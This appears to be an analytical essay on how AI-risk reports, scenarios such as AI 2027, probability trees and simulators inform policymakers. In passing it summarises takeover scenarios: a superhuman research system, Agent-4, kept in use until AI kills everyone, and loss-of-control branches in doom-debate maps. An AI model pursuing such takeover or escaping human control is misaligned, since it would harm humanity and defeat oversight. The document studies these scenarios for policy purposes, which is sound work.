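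One objection is that the authors make value judgements anyway when they decide what to cover. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, whereas the previous edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. They had sensible reasons, including the existence of the UN panel, but a minister who reads only the 2026 edition will probably spend more time on biological weapons and less on discrimination.

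Readers also find advice in reports whose authors say they give none. In a foreword to the International AI Safety Report, India's technology minister wrote that the report highlights "practical approaches" such as testing models and agreeing safety commitments in advance. Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* (2026) credited the UN panel with setting out the "policy choices needed". If readers will draw recommendations from a report anyway, its authors might do better to state what does and does not follow from the evidence.

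A more practical objection is that small governments may lack the staff to turn 150 pages of science into a decision. Scientists can help without choosing a government's goals. For example, they can write that if a government aims to keep dangerous biological knowledge from criminals, one safeguard is likely to work better than another. A government with a different aim can ignore the advice and still accept the comparison, which answers much of the argument that scientists should not give advice.

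The strongest defence of the current arrangement is that other people can do the advising. The Federation of American Scientists took its definition of losing control of AI from Bengio and colleagues. It also took their "evidence dilemma", the problem that governments may adopt bad measures if they act early and suffer serious harm if they wait for proof. It then added the recommendations that Bengio and colleagues had left out. This works well in countries with think tanks that can write such recommendations. Countries without them get the science with no help in using it, or get advice written for the US government.

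### Putting uncertainty into words

The UN panel's description of its role resembles the IPCC's. The IPCC, the climate panel, has written for governments since 1990. Each of its main reports has a Summary for Policymakers, and government delegates have to agree on every sentence of it, which usually takes about a week. Scientists who wrote the underlying report attend and can reject wording that contradicts it.

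Governments that have approved each sentence of a summary find it harder to dispute the science later, but any of them can hold up a sentence it finds awkward. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped to lead the chapter on international cooperation in the IPCC's 2014 report, complained publicly that delegates accepted his part of the summary only after almost 75 per cent of the text was removed. The full chapter remained intact, but far fewer officials read the chapters. Line-by-line approval of an AI report would put the same pressure on passages about export controls or military AI, and it would be slow. The International AI Safety Report instead lets governments comment on the text without requiring their approval.

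The IPCC has also given its probability words fixed meanings.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors use a separate scale, from very low to very high confidence, to rate how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. Separating confidence from probability is useful for AI because two forecasts of 10 per cent deserve different treatment if one comes from decades of records and the other from six people at a workshop.

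Readers can misread probability terms even when a report defines them. In a study published in 2014, David Budescu and colleagues asked more than 10,000 volunteers in 24 countries and 17 languages to read sentences from an IPCC report and say what probability the authors had in mind. Their answers were consistently closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended, so they read "very likely" as too low a probability and "very unlikely" as too high. Printing the numbers next to the words, as in "very likely (90–100%)", brought their answers closer to the official meanings.

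These were members of the public, but intelligence professionals have had the same trouble. In 1951, American analysts wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

Writers on AI often describe likelihood in words without numbers. Bengio and colleagues call it "plausible" that progress by 2030 will slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. This reflects how little anyone knows, but it doesn't help an official divide a budget among the three. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think it "highly unlikely" that people could control a superintelligence developed soon, yet two of their five scenarios assume that people can. Readers who took "highly unlikely" to mean one chance in ten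 would give those scenarios more attention than readers who took it to mean one in a thousand.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota do better in another passage, where they argue that governments should prepare for AGI or superintelligence even if the chance of either in the next five years is only 5 per cent. They use 5 per cent as a threshold, like the one for take-off in the invented stress test, rather than as an estimate. Readers who think the chance is 1 per cent, or that preparing costs too much even at 5 per cent, can therefore see exactly where they disagree.

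### Experiments on officials and briefs

Few researchers have tested whether written evidence changes what officials do. The best experiment is in *How Research Affects Policy*, which Jonas Hjort, Diana Moreira, Gautam Rao and Juan Francisco Santini published in 2021. Its two parts covered 2,150 Brazilian municipalities.

In the first part, the researchers offered mayors and other officials the results of studies of programmes for young children. The officials were willing to pay for the results and valued large studies more than small ones. After seeing the results, they changed their estimates of how well the programmes worked. In the second part, the researchers invited randomly selected mayors to a short session about sending taxpayers reminder letters, a cheap measure that had raised tax payments in earlier trials. One to two years later, a mayor's attendance had made the municipality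 about 10 percentage points more likely to use such letters.

That is a large effect for a single meeting. But only about four in ten of the invited mayors came, so every hundred invitations led to roughly 4 more municipalities sending letters (0.4 × 10). Anyone planning to brief legislators should allow for those who don't attend.

In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville asked policymakers and development staff, many of them recruited at World Bank workshops, what effect they expected a programme to have, and then showed them results. Participants changed their minds more when the results were better than expected than when they were worse. They also paid too little attention to how precise the results were.

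How far a study should change an official's estimate depends partly on the study's precision. Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school attendance by 2 percentage points, with a standard error of 2, and a study then finds a rise of 6. If the study's standard error is also 2, the official should weight both estimates equally and settle on 4. If it is 4, the official should give the study only a fifth of the weight and settle on 2.8. Someone who ignores precision would move to about the same figure in both cases, and officials can hardly avoid this mistake when a brief reports only the central estimate.

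In *What Difference Does a Policy Brief Make?* (2012), Penelope Beynon and colleagues tested a short brief based on a review of whether farming projects improve children's nutrition. The review had found little good evidence either way. The researchers randomly assigned several hundred readers from many countries to four groups. One group got the basic brief. Two got the brief with an opinion piece, which was credited by name to a well-known research director for one group and to an unnamed researcher for the other. The fourth got a brief on an unrelated subject. The researchers surveyed the readers straight afterwards, a week later and three months later.

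The brief helped people without an existing view form one that matched the evidence, but it did little to change the minds of people who already had a view. Adding the well-known director's name made readers more likely to pass the message on, though the evidence was the same. Many of the effects were self-reported, so the study provides less evidence about policy than the Brazilian one, where researchers could ask whether a municipality was sending letters.

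### What does not carry over to unprecedented risks

The Brazilian mayors faced an easy decision. Reminder letters were cheap, a mayor could order them without a new law and later stop them, and earlier trials had measured their benefit. A proposal to delay the release of an AI model has none of these advantages. Nobody has run a trial of preventing an AI catastrophe, and if the measure works, the minister who backed it will have no visible result to show. The 10-point effect therefore suggests what a good briefing can achieve in favourable conditions, and is a weaker guide to what one could achieve on AI.

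Vivalt and Coville's findings are also hard to apply to AI. If officials give too little weight to bad news, they may underreact to warnings about AI, but the bad news in the experiment was that a programme worked less well than hoped, and officials might react differently to news of a danger. The finding on precision probably matters more. Rare risks often have no standard error to report, only a spread of expert opinion, and a brief that gives the middle of that spread will make it look like a measurement.

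The nutrition brief may be the closest parallel, since its subject also lacked good evidence. It suggests that a brief on AI will have the most effect on officials who have not yet made up their minds, and that authors should reach them early. It also suggests a danger that famous names will sway officials more where evidence is thin, and both sides of the argument about AI have famous supporters.

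Researchers could test, without waiting for a catastrophe, whether naming an actor, a date and a cost in an AI recommendation makes officials more likely to act on it. They could write two versions of the same recommendation, one vague and one with all six parts, and randomly choose which version to send to each of several hundred state legislators' offices. They could then count how many offices in each group asked for a costing, requested a meeting or drafted a bill. The results would not show that the recommendation was right.

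## Reports and stories written for the public

Officials read a policy brief as part of their job, and its writer usually knows who they are. Nobody has to read a public report, so its writer must win people's attention and then help them imagine a future well enough to take it seriously, often with characters, dates and events that a brief would leave out. The writer also cannot choose who reads it. The same story about a race to build superintelligence may reach a worried voter, an investor and a defence official in Beijing, who may each draw a different lesson from it.

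### Three designs from 2025

Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project released *AI 2027* in April 2025. The same year, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, published *Advanced AI: Possible futures*, and the Foresight Institute, an American non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, published *AI Pathways*. The Metaculus workshop of the same name is a different project.

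| | *AI 2027* | *Advanced AI: Possible futures* | *AI Pathways* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Futures | One story with two endings | Five scenarios with two endings each | Two |
| Reason for choosing them | The writers' best guess | Plausible, varied and relevant to policy | Often mentioned but rarely described in detail |
| Outside help | About 25 tabletop exercises and over 100 reviewers | 20 experts, none directly affiliated with industry | 26 people, through interviews and feedback |
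| Advice | None with the story | In a separate analysis | No preferred outcome |

*AI 2027* follows OpenBrain, the fictional American company whose dilemma served as a test of strict liability. By September 2027 its newest system, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human, and a committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using it. In one ending they keep using it, and AI kills everyone by the mid-2030s. In the other they return to systems they can understand, and a small committee ends up in control of a superintelligence.

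The team wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, without a particular ending in mind. When they reached an ending, they scrapped the draft and started again. They first wrote the ending in which a race leads to disaster, because it seemed most plausible to them, and then added a second because they also wanted a more hopeful one. Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that he joined as a part-time volunteer, and his colleagues credit him with the fun parts of the story.

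They describe the story as "not a recommendation or exhortation", and the AI Futures Project repeats this at the end of the hopeful version, which it calls a way of muddling through with a good deal of luck. It does say, however, that slowing down is a better choice than racing. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) notes that the group had by then published a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, and a post on domestic regulation. For much of the time between the two scenarios, readers who wanted recommendations had to infer them from a story whose writers did not endorse many of the choices in it.

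CFG started from 25 factors that could shape AI's future and cut them to nine that were fairly independent of one another. It turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster. The nine questions have 512 combinations of answers. CFG discarded the inconsistent, implausible and irrelevant ones, grouped the rest into about ten storylines, and revised these after feedback from its experts. It decided against giving probabilities so that readers would pay attention to every future.

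Two of CFG's choices could mislead a reader who sees only the stories. It left out any future in which powerful models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more for policy. A legislator who hasn't read the methodology may conclude that such models always lead to disaster. CFG also dropped job loss from its list of factors because it saw job loss as largely a consequence of how autonomous AI becomes. But two of the UK government's scenarios combine equally capable AI with very different job losses, a contrast that a finance ministry would find more useful.

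The designs also differ in where the endings split. *AI 2027* splits at a decision, so readers can see what somebody could do differently. CFG's Plateau scenario, in which progress nearly stalls, splits on whether one company's last enormous training run succeeds. If it disappoints, investors pull out and people get cheaper, more modest and more useful AI. If it succeeds, a rival soon releases a comparable model for anyone to download, a group removes its safeguards, and criminals use it against shops and local governments. Nobody can choose the result of a training run, so this split mainly helps readers see what to prepare for.

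CFG gives its advice separately, in *The closing window for AI governance*. It wants governments to spread technical expertise through their institutions, make policy faster, and combine scenarios with specific numbers. Like the Federation of American Scientists' briefing book, the recommendations include no named official, date or cost. CFG supports them largely with present-day examples, such as Duolingo's plan to stop using contractors for work that AI can do, so it is hard to tell which recommendations depend on the ten endings. CFG also published an edition with only the stories, which readers can share without the advice.

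The Foresight Institute thought debate about AI had narrowed to a few futures, often involving AGI, short timelines or centralised control, and wanted to widen it by describing two alternatives. In "Tool AI", people get most of the benefits of AGI from powerful systems that assist them and have little ability to act alone. In "d/acc" (decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration), many groups develop technologies that make society harder to attack. The Institute describes the drawbacks of both and does not tell readers which to prefer, though choosing two fairly attractive futures out of hundreds was already a judgement about what is desirable.

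A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, questioned the Institute's statement that nearly every expert it interviewed preferred Tool AI, at least for the near term. In the reader's own survey of forum users, only one of 39 had voted for banning AI agents. The organisers replied that the experts saw Tool AI mostly as an interim arrangement and might have reacted differently to a permanent one. Anyone drafting a law would need to know whether the experts had an interim or a permanent arrangement in mind. Because the d/acc future was more specific than a general call for resilience, the same reader could also challenge its details, objecting that batteries were far too expensive to store several days' electricity, as one part of it seemed to require.

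### Who read them

*AI 2027* had by far the widest documented reach. Within days of its release, the Malaysian newspaper The Star ran a column about it, *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). The US vice-president, JD Vance, appeared to refer to the scenario in an interview that May, according to *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, Antena 3's Romanian summary of a Guardian report. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page lists congressional staffers among the players of its tabletop exercise. None of this shows that an official made a different decision because of the story.

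Evidence that officials used the other two reports is hard to find. The Foresight Institute offered $5,000 in prizes for comments on related forecasting questions on Metaculus, but its launch post on the forum received four comments, two of them from the organisers.

CFG's work may have reached governments through other analysts. Hobbs and Docherty, who later wrote the OECD's four trajectories, contributed to CFG's scenarios, as did Cass-Beggs and da Mota of the Ottawa workshop. They may have given CFG more ideas than they took from it. Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland also advised CFG, which used *AI 2027*'s estimates of available computing power as an upper limit for its own. Agreement between the two reports is therefore not independent confirmation.

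### The case for one vivid story

Kokotajlo and colleagues give several reasons for telling a single detailed story. Together they amount to something like this:

1. Claims about AI's future are often so vague that readers learn little from them.
2. A writer who has to say what happens next notices questions and connections that a general argument hides.
3. People can check specific predictions later and see who was right.
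4. Readers can benefit from a story without believing that it will come true as written.
5. A team should therefore publish its best single story, even though many of the details will be wrong.

The first premise is consistent with the difference in reach, but *AI 2027* had other advantages. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI because he thought it was acting recklessly, and his earlier forecasts had held up well. Alexander brought a large readership. Five scenarios from the same people might have reached as many people. A researcher could test this by randomly assigning readers one story or five and asking them a month later what they remembered and what they had done about it.

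The best support for the second premise comes from the writers, who say that writing out a full scenario changed their view of what was likely. Testing proposals through scenario scrutiny grew out of the same belief. But readers who receive a finished scenario skip most of the work of thinking it through. The AI Futures Project tried to get them to do some of that work by offering $100 for finding an error and $2,500 for a good rival scenario. The offer is sensible, though it will mostly attract people who already follow AI closely.

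The fifth premise doesn't quite follow from the others, because a team could write several detailed stories, as CFG did. Each would be specific enough to check, and readers would be less likely to take any one of them as the forecast, though most people will not read ten endings.

### How detail changes people's estimates

The fourth premise is the most doubtful. Every detail added to a story makes it less likely to come true. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole story has about an 11 per cent chance (0.8¹⁰). Lifland accepts this trade-off in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). The AI 2027 team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, and he thinks specific hypotheses are worth having even when each is unlikely.

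Readers tend to make the opposite judgement. In their best-known experiment on this, published in 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had been concerned with discrimination as a student. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five per cent chose the second answer, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

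They found the same thing among professionals. In 1982 they asked 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul about events that might happen the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for both events. The second estimate was more than three times as high even though it required an additional event, probably because the invasion supplied a reason for the suspension.

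An experiment with students used a flood, which is closer to the concerns of the Thames planners. One group gave an average chance of 2.2 per cent to a North American flood that drowned more than 1,000 people, while another gave 3.1 per cent to a Californian earthquake that caused such a flood.

These results do not show which estimate was wrong. The students asked only about a flood may not have thought of earthquakes, in which case 2.2 per cent was too low. Someone asked about an AI catastrophe in general may likewise guess too low because they do not think of a way it could happen, and a story can correct that by describing one. A reader who finds *AI 2027* convincing has reason to think a catastrophe somewhat more likely, while still thinking this particular sequence of events much less likely than a catastrophe of some kind. The experiments suggest that many people will not separate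 these two judgements.

Kokotajlo and colleagues try to help readers with notes inside the story. They explain in one that their uncertainty increases substantially after 2026, and in another that AI's final leap beyond human ability could be up to five times slower or faster. Tversky and Kahneman found that asking for counts instead of percentages also helps. When they asked about percentages of men in a health survey, 65 per cent of respondents committed the fallacy, but only 25 per cent did when they asked how many men out of 100. Scenario writers could therefore begin by stating how many futures out of 100 they expect to resemble the one they describe.

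### When the dates pass

Part of the value of a specific story is that events can show its writers were wrong. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, written in February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario with what had happened. Where they had given numbers, progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as they predicted. Most of their other predictions were on schedule. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave a more flattering 75 per cent, but they thought this a worse measure. In July, with more data, they raised their 65 per cent estimate to about 75 per cent.

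In the story, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, roughly 21 to 32 months after publication. At 65 per cent of that pace, the same events would happen about 32 to 49 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected further delays from slower growth in computing power and staff, before counting any help from AI itself.

Critics and supporters used the later dates differently. In January 2026, Antena 3 ran a headline saying that the end was coming later. By then the team expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive around 2034. Antena 3 also noted that Gary Marcus, a retired neuroscience professor and long-standing sceptic, had dismissed *AI 2027* as fiction. Kokotajlo replied that his team's estimates were already later than 2027 when they published, and had since moved a little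 later. His reply was accurate, but the year in the title makes it hard for the public to remember that the original estimates were later than 2027.

Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), a business commentary from April, used the grading to argue for more urgency. It reported that progress had been about two-thirds as fast as predicted and that AGI would probably arrive between 2029 and 2032. But its advice to companies did not depend on the grade. It told them that the delay hardly mattered, because institutions would take more than a decade to absorb existing AI even if all progress stopped.

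The forecast then moved back to an earlier date. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" at some point in 2027. By this they mean, roughly, a system that a company would rather rely on alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this only a 50% chance before 2029.

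The main new evidence was METR's assessment of Anthropic, in which METR guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, 80 per cent of the 0.9 increase is 0.72, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The calculation covers only how much AI is speeding up its own development, so other measures could still have lagged behind the story. The calculation also depends on METR's guess about a single company.

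A ministry that followed the headline date would have relaxed in January and rushed in November, even though the uncertainty range always included both headline dates.

### How readers remembered *The Limits to Growth*

In 1972 Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens published *The Limits to Growth*, a report to the Club of Rome, an international group of business people, officials and scientists. Their computer model, World3, linked population, industry, food, pollution and natural resources. They ran it to 2100 under various assumptions. In the "standard run", which assumed no major change in how the world worked, population and industry grew until resources became scarce, then collapsed during the twenty-first century. In other runs, societies limited their growth early enough to reach a stable state. The book sold millions of copies.

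Meadows and colleagues wrote in *The Limits to Growth* that their graphs showed only how the system tended to behave and were not exact predictions. Many readers still took them as predictions, and the book gave them some reason to, because it also stated that if growth continued unchanged, the "most probable result" would be a sudden and uncontrollable decline.

Some critics went further and claimed that the book had predicted when resources would run out, which it had not. One of its tables showed how long known reserves of various minerals would last if consumption kept growing at the same rate. Oil would last 20 years, or 50 if the true reserves were five times larger. In 1989 the journalist Ronald Bailey wrote in *Forbes* that the book had predicted the world would run out of oil by 1992 and gold by 1981. Neither happened, and many people took this as proof that the book was wrong, although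 its standard run did not show a collapse until well into the 21st century.

Better objections got less attention because they were harder to fit into a headline than a missed date. Researchers at the University of Sussex argued in 1973 that the model's results depended heavily on pessimistic assumptions about technology. Defenders have overstated their case too. In 2008 the Australian physicist Graham Turner found that thirty years of data matched the standard run fairly well. But the model still showed growth in 2000, so a match until then is weak evidence about whether the collapse will follow.

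*AI 2027* is more exposed to this treatment because its dates are actual predictions, and one of them is in the title. It is also easier to correct, since its writers publicly graded its predictions within a year and have announced several changes to their forecast. Supporters and opponents of *The Limits to Growth*, by contrast, could argue for decades about what it had claimed. Leaving out dates spares a report's writers embarrassment, but readers can learn little from the report when events turn out differently.

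### Forecasts that change the future

Meadows and colleagues hoped that people would act on the standard run and so prevent it. A forecast can also help bring about what it describes. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, which began as Gordon Moore's observation about the progress of computer chips. The industry adopted it as a target and planned research around it, and Moore later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Forecasts of rapid AI progress could likewise speed up that progress by attracting money and talent, while forecasts of slow progress could reduce investment or make governments complacent.

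*AI 2027* could encourage the race it warns against. In the story, Chinese spies steal an American model, and OpenBrain's managers hesitate to stop because their rival is close behind. An American official could finish the story more afraid of China than of AI and push for faster development. Chinese officials might see this and do the same. In the interview where he appeared to mention the scenario, Vance wondered whether China would pause if the United States did. He could easily have thought this without reading the scenario, so the interview is weak evidence that the story had any such effect.

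Kokotajlo and colleagues can reply that they aimed for accuracy, and that their story discourages racing because racing ends in human extinction. They say they want people to debate how to steer towards a better outcome. They also note that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already predicted AGI within five years, so the companies hardly needed a story to make them race. And if forecasters kept such work private, the companies would still make their own plans, but the public would have less chance to object.

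These are good reasons to publish, but the risk remains because people who know the story only from a news report may never read the ending or the disclaimer. Nobody has measured whether *AI 2027* has done more to encourage racing or caution.

Stating conditions clearly would help. Lifland and colleagues assume in their November forecast that there will be no substantial deliberate slowdown. If governments or companies slow down and no superhuman researcher appears in 2027, the forecast will not have failed, and it may have contributed to the delay. But the headline, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", leaves out the condition, so people who remember only the headline will count the forecast as another missed date, even if the warning helped cause the delay.

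The Foresight Institute hopes to use the same effect for good, by describing futures that people might choose to build. Moore's Law is only partly an encouraging precedent. Chip makers kept pace with it because, as Moore explained, any company that didn't would fall behind. Under Tool AI, a company would have to limit how far its systems can act alone while its competitors might not, so commercial pressure would make the prophecy less likely to come true unless governments changed the incentives.

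## Interactive tools and tabletop exercises

Readers of a printed report can't easily test how much its conclusions depend on an assumption they doubt. Interactive tools let people change an input and see what follows, while tabletop exercises bring them together in a room to argue about a decision. The main kinds of interactive tool differ in what the user can change.

| Kind of tool | What the user can change | What the designers have fixed | What the user gets back |
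|---|---|---|---|
| Probability tree | The probability of each branch | The branches | The probability of each outcome |
| Simulator | Policies or other inputs | The equations linking inputs to results | Projected results |
| Dashboard of expert judgement | The choice of chart | The ratings | A ranking or comparison |
| Tabletop exercise | The players' decisions | The crisis and how it develops | The other players' reactions |

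People can spend an hour with any of these without noticing how much of the answer the designers settled in advance.

### Probability trees

*Map of AI Futures* is an interactive flowchart one person built as a personal project. White nodes are questions about how AI will develop, grey nodes are intermediate states, and red, yellow and green nodes are bad, ambiguous and good outcomes. For each question, the user moves a slider to set a conditional probability, the chance of a given answer if events have reached that point. The program then calculates the total probability of each kind of outcome, using the same arithmetic as in the power-company example. Clicking on a node restarts the calculation from there. The user can also send the settings as a link to somebody who disagrees.

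One user reported believing that AI had about a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction, an 88 per cent chance of leading to utopia and a 2 per cent chance of something in between. After they set the sliders, the map gave 8.9 per cent for extinction, 1.1 per cent for a good outcome and 90 per cent for the ambiguous outcomes. The user's answers to the separate questions may have contradicted their overall view, which is the kind of mistake a tree should expose. Or, as the user suspected, the map may have too few routes to a good outcome. The final percentages fit either explanation, so they can't be read as a measure of the user's beliefs alone, separate from the designer's choice of branches.

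Another user thought the chance of making AI safe would be very different if developers paused and then resumed, and wanted a separate branch for that case. A government considering a pause would need the same branch, because a pause could help mainly by improving the chance of making AI safe.

Herrington, in *We made a map of the doom debate*, describes a 2026 tree for people with opposed views about AI and catastrophe. Herrington led the project at AI Safety Camp, a research programme. The first split is between worlds where AI makes the catastrophe more likely ("AI-driven") and all other worlds:

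P(catastrophe) = P(AI-driven) × P(catastrophe if AI-driven) + P(not AI-driven) × P(catastrophe if not AI-driven)

Suppose a user gives AI-driven worlds a 0.6 chance, with a 0.2 chance of catastrophe in them and 0.05 elsewhere. The overall chance of catastrophe is then 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14. Three more questions divide up the AI-driven worlds: whether the danger comes mainly from one AI or from several; if from one, whether that AI has an internal model of the danger; and if it does, whether it expects the danger to occur. A simple missile-detection system with the power to order retaliation could be dangerous without any such model.

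The tree also helps two people find out where they disagree. In Herrington's example, one person thinks several AIs together would pose a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and the other thinks 15 per cent. If the first person adopted the second's figure, their overall estimate would rise by 2.2 percentage points, and if the second adopted the first's, theirs would fall by 2.4. Both changes are less than half of the five-point disagreement because each person gives that branch less than an even chance (2.2 ÷ 5 = 44 per cent and 2.4 ÷ 5 = 48 per cent). Agreeing on a branch can even widen the gap between their overall estimates, if the person who is more pessimistic overall is more hopeful about that branch and adopts the other's figure.

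The tree is more useful for debate than for making decisions, because all four splits concern where the danger comes from and none concerns anything a government could do. Commenters wanted questions about whether governments would take the risk seriously, whether current safety techniques would keep working, and whether states would sign a strong treaty. Herrington's team wanted a structure that everyone could accept, even if parts of it meant nothing to some users. People who argue about policy disagree on the branches, so a tree designed to avoid that disagreement will also tend to leave out policies.

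Even a neutral branch can be hard to apply. In a follow-up post, also called *We made a map of the Doom Debate*, the team explains that branches at the same level must not overlap and must add up to 100 per cent. Someone who expects AI to prevent more catastrophes than it causes, but still fears that it will cause one, therefore has to place this future among the worlds that are not AI-driven, where readers are unlikely to look for a danger from AI. Herrington concedes that the team found this split hard to define and argued about it.

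A more systematic way to choose branches is to ask which answers would change people's minds. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and drew up 75 forecasting questions. They then estimated how much people would learn from each answer about the chance of human extinction from AI. This method relies less on one designer's taste, though the interviewees could still overlook a possibility. Building a tree may help people notice what they have missed. Herrington's group realized it had been assuming that dangerous AI would want to do harm, and came to see mistakes by well-meaning AI as much more likely than it had thought. Like the scenario writers, the builders probably learned more than most users will.

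### A climate simulator and its evaluations

En-ROADS is a computer model of energy and climate from the non-profit Climate Interactive. In a workshop, participants propose policies such as a carbon price, better energy efficiency or less deforestation. A facilitator enters each one, and the group immediately sees the effect on global temperature. Climate Interactive's *The En-ROADS Climate Workshop* gives participants the goal of keeping warming well below 2°C.

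In the model, energy sources compete with one another. Each has an "attractiveness" that depends on its cost, technical feasibility and policies such as a planned phase-out. A tax on coal makes coal less attractive, so people burn less of it, emissions fall and the world warms more slowly. *Optimizing Climate Policy through C-ROADS and En-ROADS Analysis* (2023) explains that policies are separate from background assumptions. An official who doubts an assumption can therefore change it and quickly see whether the favoured policy still works.

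The largest study of how the workshops affect decision-makers covered 949 people in 37 sessions, surveying them before and after. Participants included state representatives, foreign-service officers and energy executives, and Climate Interactive's *New Research* (2026) also lists mayors and members of Congress. They became better at telling effective climate policies from ineffective ones, felt a closer personal connection to climate change and felt more able to act on it.

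Only about 32 per cent of participants completed both surveys, according to UMass Lowell, the university of lead author Juliette Rooney-Varga. That is roughly 300 people, and they may have been the keenest. If the other two-thirds gained nothing, the average gain among all participants was about a third of the measured gain. Participants could also have guessed which answers the organisers hoped to see in the second survey.

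An earlier study, *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action*, used a related model in a mock UN negotiation. The share of participants who understood how carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere rose from 33 to 50 per cent. Their intention to act rose by 0.28 standard deviations, usually regarded as a small effect. People who opposed government regulation gained at least as much as those who favoured it, which suggests that the exercise does not only influence people who are already sympathetic. Participants' desire to learn and do more afterwards was associated with changes in their feelings, but not with gains in knowledge.

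That last result should worry anyone who plans a simulator for AI. If feelings move people to act, a vivid simulator could motivate officials just as well when its equations are wrong. Climate Interactive has some protection against this because it checks its models against the larger ones that the IPCC uses. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than a correct prediction, since the models may share a mistake. But climate scientists can also test their models against decades of measurements and well-understood physics.

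### Why AI has no equivalent

Economists do not yet agree, even roughly, on how AI will affect growth. Shenk (2026), in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, found forecasts that AI would add from 0.1 to 30 per cent to annual growth over the next decade. By the end of it, the lowest figure would make the economy about 1 per cent larger than it would otherwise have been, and the highest would make it almost 14 times as large (1.3¹⁰). Modellers cannot choose a value in that range from historical data, because the AI systems in question are new or do not exist yet.

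Anthropic tried to avoid this by leaving the assumptions to the user. In its simulator *What will our economic future look like?*, published in September 2026, users set how many tasks AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it, how much it will do by itself, how far it will raise productivity, and how long workers will need to find new jobs. The simulator then projects the American economy in 2030. Anthropic also gives three scenarios of its own. The last column here multiplies GDP by the workers' share.

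| Scenario | GDP in 2030 | AI's effect on GDP | Workers' share | Workers' total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | $34.1 trillion | +1.6% | 59.4% | $20.3 trillion |
| Substantial | $36.3 trillion | +8.3% | 56.1% | $20.4 trillion |
| Extreme | $44.4 trillion | +32.4% | 45.2% | $20.1 trillion |

The last column is relevant to the job-loss pathway. In RAND's games, players expected income-tax receipts to shrink as AI displaced workers. In Anthropic's model, workers' total income stays at about $20 trillion even in the extreme scenario, because much higher earnings outside office work offset office workers' job losses and pay cuts of over 10 per cent. Receipts could still fall if office workers pay higher rates of tax. A finance minister who had heard only the players would have expected the tax base itself to shrink, and the model gives the minister a reason to ask the department for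 a proper estimate.

The minister could not use Anthropic's simulator to choose a remedy, however, because it leaves out policy responses. A user cannot add a tax on AI profits and see how employment changes, the way an En-ROADS user can add a carbon tax and see how the temperature changes. The simulator also leaves out financial crises, advanced robots and catastrophes. Anthropic published several criticisms from the economists who reviewed a draft. Some doubted that the occupations most exposed to AI would shrink at all, while more than one thought the model might understate how far AI could speed up technological progress. A user therefore does not know whether the model overstates or understates AI's effects. Anthropic also sells the technology it is modelling, though the published criticisms make its assumptions easier to challenge.

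### A dashboard of expert ratings

MIT's *Delphi findings* uses interactive charts to show how its expert panel rated 24 AI risks on a five-point scale from negligible to catastrophic. In a Delphi survey, experts give their judgements over several rounds and see the group's answers in between. One set of ratings assumes business as usual and another "pragmatic mitigations". The user can sort the risks, group them by subject, read experts' comments and switch the mitigations on or off, but cannot change a rating.

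The choice of chart can reverse a ranking. Suppose that 20 per cent of the ratings for one risk are catastrophic (5) and the rest negligible (1), while every rating for another risk falls in the middle (3). The dashboard's default view sorts by the share of catastrophic ratings, so the first risk ranks higher, with 20 per cent against zero. If the user switches to average severity, the second risk ranks higher, with 3 against 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8. A campaign group and an industry body could each take a screenshot of whichever view supported its position.

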